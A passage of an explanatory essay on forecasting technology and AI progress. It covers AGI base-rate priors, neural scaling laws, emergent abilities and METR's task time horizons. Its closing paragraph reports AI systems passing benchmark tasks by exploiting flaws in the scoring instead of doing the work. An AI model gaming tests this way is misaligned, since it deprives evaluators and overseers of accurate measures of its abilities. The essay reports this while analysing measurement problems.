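The formula works as if the forecaster had already seen 1/p attempts, one of which succeeded. Davidson's central value for p is 1/300, equivalent to one success and 299 failures. If nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since 1956, that adds 70 failures, and the chance for the next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%, less than a fifth below the initial 0.33%. With Laplace's starting value, the same 70 failures would lower the estimate from 50% to 1.4%.

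The table applies the formula from 2026 and shows how much the result depends on p and on the year in which serious attempts began. Davidson considers 2000 as an alternative to 1956 because computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable around 2000.

| First-year chance, p | Next year, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 1956 | Next ten years, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
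| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 27% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Within Davidson's preferred range for p, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, the ten-year chance varies about sixfold. The starting year matters much less, unless it is very early. Counting from 5000 BC, because people have arguably tried to automate their work since then, would add almost 7,000 years of failure and cut next year's chance to about 0.01%. But Davidson argues that an ancient year involved much less technological effort than a modern one. If each year counts in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 is worth only 139 to 220 modern years, and next year's chance is just under 0.2%.

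The choice of what counts as an attempt can matter more. Besides calendar years, Davidson tries counting percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers or in the computing power used to develop AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so many attempts would fall within a few years. In his 2020 calculation, the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. Combining the approaches gave about 8%, and other assumptions he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%.

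### Where does the starting probability come from?

Davidson estimates p from past achievements that might be comparable to AGI. One group consists of 11 goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached, in a median time of 75 years. He lowers the estimate because the list leaves out goals that were never reached. He also uses the conjecture data, which suggest a p of about 1/170. These are his best data, but he considers them the least relevant because proving a theorem probably isn't much like building AGI. He describes all his arguments about p as fairly weak.

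A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of the method, calls the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson can partly answer this objection. A forecaster can start with a longer period, assuming for example a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, and use that to work out p, the first trial's probability. The forecast for the year after 70 years of failure is then 0.4%, whether each trial lasts a month or a year. But the forecaster still has to choose the 10% and cannot derive it from data on AGI.

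The formula also leaves out everything about a technology except that it hasn't arrived. Between 2020 and 2026, AI systems improved greatly, yet the formula's yearly chance of AGI fell slightly, from 1/364 to 1/370. Davidson acknowledges that his method excludes evidence about how close researchers are, which some people consider the most important evidence. He intends the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using that evidence. When progress toward a technology is visible, this adjustment may matter more than the original estimate.

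### Can S-curves add up to an exponential?

Some forecasters think they can rely on new inventions arriving without knowing what they will be. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known version of this argument. He divided the history of computing into five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each followed an S-curve and gave way to the next as it approached its limit, so computing power per dollar kept growing at least exponentially throughout the twentieth century.

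The mathematics works if the new technologies arrive regularly. Suppose that each has a ceiling a times as high as the previous one and arrives T years later. If f is the shape of a single S-curve, the total is

S(t) = … + f(t) + a·f(t − T) + a²·f(t − 2T) + …

After T years, each curve has reached the point where its successor's scaled-down copy would be, so every term is a times the term before it was T years earlier. Therefore

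S(t + T) = a·S(t).

The total grows by a factor of *a* every *T* years, so its growth is exponential apart from small waves. If each technology has ten times the ceiling of the last and arrives ten years later, the total grows by an average of 26% a year.

Extending such a trend assumes that each new technology will arrive on time. If the next one and all those after it come ten years late, the forecast will be ten times too high. Past data can't rule this out, because the earlier exponential growth depended only on technologies that people had already invented. A model that explains AI progress as the sum of two S-curves depends on the same kind of assumption about what comes next.

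Computing is also a favourable example because new technologies kept replacing old ones. Atlantic passengers went from sail to steam, then to propeller aircraft and jets, and in 1976 to the supersonic Concorde. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003 without a faster replacement, so crossings became slower. Even in computing, whether a successor arrived depends on the measure, since no new technology restored the growth in processor clock speed after it stalled.

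### Popper's argument against predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought there was a logical barrier to predicting breakthroughs. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods, because anyone who knew today what people will discover only tomorrow would already have made the discovery. He also argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history either.

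Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated the point with a person in the Stone Age who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. To explain the prediction, the person has to describe a wheel, and in doing so has already invented it.

The wheel example makes Popper's argument look stronger than it is, because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing it. People can often describe an achievement long before they know how to bring it about. Mathematicians know what would settle P versus NP but don't have the proof, and physicists could discuss an atomic bomb years before anyone could build one. Popper's argument shows that nobody can predict the contents of a proof before finding it, but people can still estimate the chance that somebody will find one.

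Forecasters can also predict a rate without knowing what will produce it. A life insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, Hisano and Sornette fitted the growth in the number of solved conjectures, about 3.5% a year, without knowing how mathematicians would solve the next one. Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as when economists predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

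This reply works best when there are many similar events. An insurer has thousands of customers, so a large error about one of them hardly affects the total. But progress in computing may depend on a single successor to the present technology, and an average rate is little help if that successor turns out to be impossible. The rate also depends partly on the discoveries themselves. The superconductors found in 1986 and 1987 led researchers to a whole family of similar materials, and nobody could have predicted from a count of earlier discoveries how fast the record temperature for superconductivity would then rise.

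### Forecasting rates from patents

Researchers can use patents to estimate how fast a technology is improving when nobody has recorded its performance. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020, final version 2021), Singh, Triulzi and Magee sorted the US patent system into 1,757 technologies, each defined by what it does and the scientific knowledge it uses.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee based their estimates on the network formed when patents cite earlier patents. A patent's centrality measures its importance in this network, based on how citations connect it to others. Earlier research had found that technologies whose patents are more central tend to improve faster. Singh and colleagues used this relationship, which comes from 30 technologies with measured performance, to predict a rate of improvement for each of the 1,757 technologies.

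According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, predicted improvement rates range from 2% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% a year for a type of information-exchange software. More than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year, and those with more patents are not much more likely to improve quickly. The fastest-improving technologies are mostly based on software and algorithms.

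The estimates for software are also the hardest to check. Singh told MIT News that people have rarely, if ever, measured performance in software and clinical medicine for long enough to calculate a rate directly. The 30 measured technologies account for less than 15% of US patents. In Basnet and Magee's similar set of 27, the fastest improved by 65% a year, so a prediction of 216% extends the relationship far beyond the available evidence. Even the slowest technologies get a positive predicted rate, although Way and colleagues believe that most technologies' costs have barely fallen.

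Patents can give a rough rate of improvement for an existing technology that has no performance record. An investor could use such rates to help decide which of two young technologies is likely to improve faster. The method can't give the date of a jump, because it predicts an average rate, and it can't be used for a new invention until somebody has patented it.

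## Do scaling laws make AI capabilities predictable?

A scaling law is a fitted relation between an AI model's error and its size, training data or computing power. Like Wright's law, it has no term for time.

This error is usually training loss. Language models learn by predicting text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 1/2 gives 0.69, and 1/100 gives 4.6. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the model's parameters, which here means the millions or billions of numbers inside the model, not the two or three free parameters of a growth curve.

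### Loss falls as a power law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in computing power, as long as the other factors weren't holding it back. For a model with N parameters, the law was

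loss = (N₀/N)^0.076,

where N₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. The table gives the three exponents and what they imply if the power laws continue.

| Quantity increased | Exponent | Effect of doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | Loss falls 5% | About 9,000-fold |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | Loss falls 6% | About 1,500-fold |
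| Computing power, spent in the best way | 0.050 | Loss falls 3% | About a million-fold |

The relation between loss and computing power held over eight orders of magnitude, a far wider range than most experience curves cover. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice and built very large models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

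In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times when the computing budget grows tenfold. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the schedule by which developers shrink the adjustments to a model's parameters during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so their losses after short stretches of training were higher than they would have been with a shorter schedule. This made smaller amounts of data look less useful than they were. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews later studies that looked for other causes. One was that Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the parameters that convert tokens into numbers when measuring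 a model's size.

### Working through Hoffmann's formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted an equation with a term for each source of error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with perfect prediction, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. With the published values, the formula is

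L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For N = 7 × 10¹⁰, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. For D = 1.4 × 10¹², D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

The same formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, which used about as much computing power as Chinchilla. Gopher's size term is smaller, at 0.052, but its data term is larger, at 0.251. Gopher's loss corresponds to a typical probability of 13.6% for the correct next token, and Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 to 14.4%. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

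The formula also gives the best split of a budget. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, a model 1% larger has to make do with about 1% less data. The larger model reduces the loss by 1% of αA/N^α, and the missing data raise it by 1% of βB/D^β. At the best split these two changes cancel, which means that

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Since N times D is proportional to the computing power C, the best N grows as C^(β/(α + β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and size and data grow at the same rate.

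Chinchilla fails this test with the published values. The left side is 0.34 × 0.083, or 0.028, and the right side is 0.28 × 0.163, or 0.046. Under the formula, the optimal model is therefore smaller and trained on more data than the one Hoffmann and colleagues used.

### What was wrong with the published fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's published formula fitted the data badly. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart in Hoffmann's paper. This gave them 240 training runs after they set aside five outliers.

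One cause was rounding. The paper printed the exponent as 0.28, but its source file had 0.2849, and the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues, when fitting the model, mistakenly averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the software stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

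The same mistake produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent β/(α + β). According to Besiroglu and colleagues, such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The 80% interval that Besiroglu's team calculated was about 50 times as wide.

The table shows each version's prediction for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times as many parameters trained on ten times as much data, which takes 100 times the computing power.

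| Version of the formula | Floor | Size term | Data term | Chinchilla's loss | Loss with 100 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The main practical advice still holds after the correction. Besiroglu's fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the published formula implies about 70. The corrected fit also agrees with two simpler methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used to estimate the best split of compute between parameters and training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* tested the advice under various changes to the analysis and confirmed it.

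The long-range forecasts were worse. At 100 times the computing power, the published formula predicts a loss slightly below the floor in Besiroglu's version, which is the limit that loss approaches as computing power grows. Estimating a floor from models whose losses are still well above it is as hard as estimating the ceiling of an S-curve from its early points.

Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's way of letting size and data interact. In one of its tests, when both formulas were fitted to a reduced set of runs, the new one's errors in extrapolating far beyond the data were about a sixth of Hoffmann's, but with the full set the two did about equally well. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power law unclear, and without an accepted explanation, researchers can't derive from theory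 where it should stop.

### Predicting GPT-4 before it existed

OpenAI used a scaling law to make a real forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting the equation

L(C) = aC^b + c

to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, C. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The text for the test was OpenAI's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate.

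OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 extrapolated much further than most hindcasts do, and OpenAI made it before knowing the answer. But it is a single case from a company that chose what to publish. The GPT-4 Technical Report doesn't give the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The small models also used the same methods as GPT-4, and scaling laws should work best under that condition.

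OpenAI also tried to predict something more useful, GPT-4's success at writing short programs. It sorted problems from the HumanEval benchmark into six groups by difficulty and extrapolated from models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because small models almost never solve very hard problems, and extrapolating a success rate requires them to succeed at least occasionally. The method is therefore least able to predict the most surprising abilities.

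### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some abilities seem to be absent from small models and present in large ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls these abilities emergent and lists dozens of examples. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply beyond that point. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored much higher.

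Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with a similar design and about eight times the computing power. A forecast based on either the flat trend or the developers' explanation would have been wrong.

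The scoring method may explain much of this. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, consider an answer that counts as correct only if all k of its tokens are correct. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, then

accuracy = p^k.

| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy on a 5-token answer | Accuracy on a 20-token answer |
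|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

When a task requires a long answer, a model can improve a great deal before its score rises noticeably above zero. On a test with 100 questions, most of the smaller scores would also come out as exactly zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, the results showed that even the small models scored above chance. They then examined claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the claims involved one of two scoring rules, an exact match or a multiple-choice mark, which give no credit for being close. They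 also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even in models that scored near chance. But the improvement in loss didn't explain why scores began to rise when they did, or allow anyone to predict when they would.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises further problems with forecasting from smooth measures. People often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program that is almost right may not run. Researchers may also find a suitable smooth measure only after an ability has appeared, which is too late for a forecast. Even with a suitable measure, small forecast errors grow when converted into the final score. If a forecaster expects each token to be right 95% of the time and the true figure is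 97%, accuracy on a 20-token answer will be 54% instead of the predicted 36%.

Later experiments found sudden changes that scoring can't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models through training, measuring both their accuracy and the probability they give to the correct answer. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, both measures stayed flat until the training loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. A forecaster who knew the threshold for an ability like this could predict when a larger model would reach it, but researchers find the threshold by watching some model pass it.

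Chance also affects capabilities. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used during training. Their results fall into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even when the score is continuous. Where this happens, a curve through the average would describe hardly any actual models, and a forecaster could at best give the probability that a model lands in the better cluster.

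*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same time, including the vocabulary the models used. The result may not carry over to large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of sudden change but not all. That seems right, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden rise in a test score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, but they didn't show that such changes never happen.

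### How often does a task follow a simple trend?

Emergent abilities are one of several ways task scores can depart from a smooth curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related scores to loss. Only 18, or 39%, followed a simple, predictable curve. On the others, scores got worse as models improved, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

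The text used to measure loss mattered too. On a question-answering test called CoQA, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. Three showed different trends, although both studies had trained models on some of the same data. For example, scores on a test of common sense rose steadily in one study but changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer choices.

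The 39% comes from one set of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may make more tasks predictable. One of the three disagreements arose only because the models in one study covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal a trend. But Lourie and colleagues' result still means that a forecaster can't assume a task will follow the loss curve without checking that task first.

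Predictions improve when they don't have to follow a simple formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. However, the network learned from existing models, and a low average error can hide a large error on a task that suddenly becomes possible.

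*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes another difficulty in predicting capabilities from computing power. In controlled experiments, accuracy often follows a simple power law in computing power, but the models that companies release differ in many other ways. In particular, further training can raise a model's scores substantially without changing the computing power used for its initial training.

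### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. It became a major source of growth with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1.

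Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) studying how performance grows with this kind of training. Their measure was the share of mathematics problems a model solved, which can't exceed 100%, and they found that an S-curve gave more stable fits than a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

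R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the computing power that yields half the possible gain. The curve is logistic, with the logarithm of computing power in place of time, and B determines how steep it is. If B is 2, a model gets 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that amount, and 94% at four times, so returns diminish quickly beyond C_mid.

In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. In a second test, on a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Three repetitions of a smaller run suggested an error of about 0.02 in the curve's estimated ceiling. These are good predictions, but they extend to only two or three times the compute used to fit the curve, while the prediction of GPT-4's loss extended to 10,000 times.

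The ceiling applies only to a particular recipe, meaning a fixed set of training methods. In one experiment, computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers also raised it, although it slowed progress at first. A larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Someone who fitted an S-curve to the original recipe's results could have estimated its ceiling correctly and still been wrong about how far reinforcement learning could go.

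Khatri and colleagues held the model and training data fixed and tested mainly on problems like those in training. They saw similar gains on a separate mathematics competition, but left open how well the curves predict performance on unfamiliar problems.

Newer work confirms that short extrapolations are reliable but is less clear about the shape of the curve. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computing power both fit the data with an average R² above 0.99. Forecasts for up to twice the computing power were reliable for mathematics and average scores but varied more for coding and planning. The plateau that would distinguish the S-curve from the line appears only late in training, after more computing than most researchers can afford.

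*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's loss after initial training strongly predicts its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, so scaling laws for the two stages might combine into one forecast. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which isn't about language models, finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in computing power.

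### New recipes and future budgets

A scaling law predicts what will happen if developers use more resources with an existing training method. Hoffmann's formula has terms for parameters and training text, but none for reinforcement learning, so nobody could have used it to forecast the gains from reasoning models. As with any new invention, developers must try a new training method at small scale before they can fit a curve to the results and estimate what a larger run will achieve.

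Even with a known recipe, a forecaster needs to know how fast resources will grow. Under Kaplan's law, reducing the loss by 10% takes about eight times the computing power. If developers quadruple their computing power every year, they will reach that target in about a year and a half. If they only double it, they will need three years, and if budgets stop growing, they may never reach it with that recipe. The scaling law is the same in all three cases, but the dates depend on company revenues, investors, chip production and electricity supplies. Under Hoffmann's advice, developers using 100 times the computing power also need about ten times as much training data, which they have to find or create.

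Spending on AI may be harder to predict than the loss it buys, just as solar production proved harder to extrapolate than solar costs.

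## How solid is the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete?

METR's time-horizon chart plots the length of task that each leading system can complete against the system's release date. Unlike a scaling law, the trend does not take into account a system's size, training or cost. According to the statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian, the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. It therefore matters how METR calculates a doubling time from test results, and how much the answer depends on the tasks it chose.

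### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. Each has written instructions and an automatic check that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

METR first times people doing the tasks. According to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions as the AI systems. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. METR has no valid times for 29% of the tasks, so it estimates their length.

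METR then runs each AI system on each task several times, usually six or eight, and checks whether any attempts passed by cheating. To turn the results into a single number, it assumes that the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) depend on the task's length, t:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

This is a logistic curve with the logarithm of task length in place of time. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Software finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

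Suppose a system passes 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of 16 as the length rises by a factor of 16, so β is 1. The odds are even at the square root of 30 × 480, or 120 minutes, so the system's 50% horizon is two hours. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The curve also predicts that it will pass two-thirds of its attempts at one-hour tasks.

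Real curves can be much shallower than the one in the invented example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimate for the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The two horizons differ by a factor of almost 11, compared with 4 in the example, so β is about 0.58.

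The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. The line's slope gives the doubling time. For example, in TH1.1, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) has one of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, in 29 months, so the horizon doubled every 4.9 months. METR fits its line to all the systems that were the best available when they came out, rather than just two.

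All this works only if the time people need for a task is a good guide to how difficult it is for AI systems, and for these tasks it is. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the systems of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that take people more than about four hours.

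### The doubling time depends on the tasks and the starting year

The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite of 170 tasks (TH1) with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It then retested 14 of the 33 systems.

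| System | Released | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) | 95% interval on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The early horizon went down and the later ones went up, so the trend line became steeper. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 6.2 months on the old tasks and every 4.9 months on the new ones. Both figures cover the same systems and dates, and METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. METR also switched to different testing software, which had a small effect.

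The starting year matters even more. The last column below shows the horizon each TH1.1 trend would give after one year, starting from Opus 4.5's TH1.1 horizon of 320 minutes.

| Systems included | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | About 90 hours |

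The match in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Both lines use the same old values for those models, and points at the ends of a series strongly influence its slope. If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, changing the starting year should have had little effect on the doubling time beyond chance. The shorter doubling times in later windows may reflect faster progress since 2024, but those windows also contain fewer systems. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure and none for the 89-day figure.

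The intervals for the old and new tasks overlap, but METR warns against concluding that the change of suite made no real difference. Each interval shows how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

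A further update on 20 November 2026 used longer tasks, known as TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days). That falls between the 89 days METR found for systems since 2024 and the 131 days for those since 2023. The new tasks were needed because METR had labelled any TH1.1 measurement above 16 hours unreliable since May.

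METR also tested other shapes for the trend and found that, for systems released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. METR considers an S-curve a poor choice because the horizon's growth shows no sign of slowing and early data can't reliably show where a ceiling would be. Neither reason rules out a ceiling.

### How precisely can METR measure the best systems?

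METR estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. A single new point is therefore weak evidence about whether the trend has changed.

The cause is a shortage of tasks that the best systems fail. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a system can solve and others that it can't, to find the task length at which the system goes from succeeding to failing. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit. David Rein of METR described the measurement as extremely noisy and urged people to take that literally.

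The lengths of the long tasks are also not well known. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, and relies on estimates for the rest. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours, or 64. Timing people helps only somewhat, since 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of the true length.

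Errors in the estimated task lengths probably make the horizons of the best systems too long. Among the tasks with the longest estimates, more will be overestimated than underestimated, because overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. METR tried to measure the effect by adding extra noise to the task lengths, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggests the 50% horizons of the leading systems should be about 30% lower, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

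The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of curve. METR fits a logistic curve, which can account for failures on very easy tasks only by sloping gently, and this pushes the 50% horizon further out. Opus 4.6 had occasionally failed such tasks. When METR recalculated its horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve dropped more steeply. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

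A mistake in METR's software also caused a similar problem. A penalty in the fitting procedure made all the curves less steep. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier ones. The January figures in the tables above predate the correction.

A few tasks can also change the result. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained a system on those tasks. Leaving them out changes most systems' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that difference comes from five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of them, which Opus 4.5 had never passed, and made large gains on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how strongly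 a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Cheating has since become a larger problem. Some systems pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the system's time horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. Testing on more tasks would not settle which is right, because the answer depends on whether the forecaster wants to know what the system can do or what it will do when given a job.

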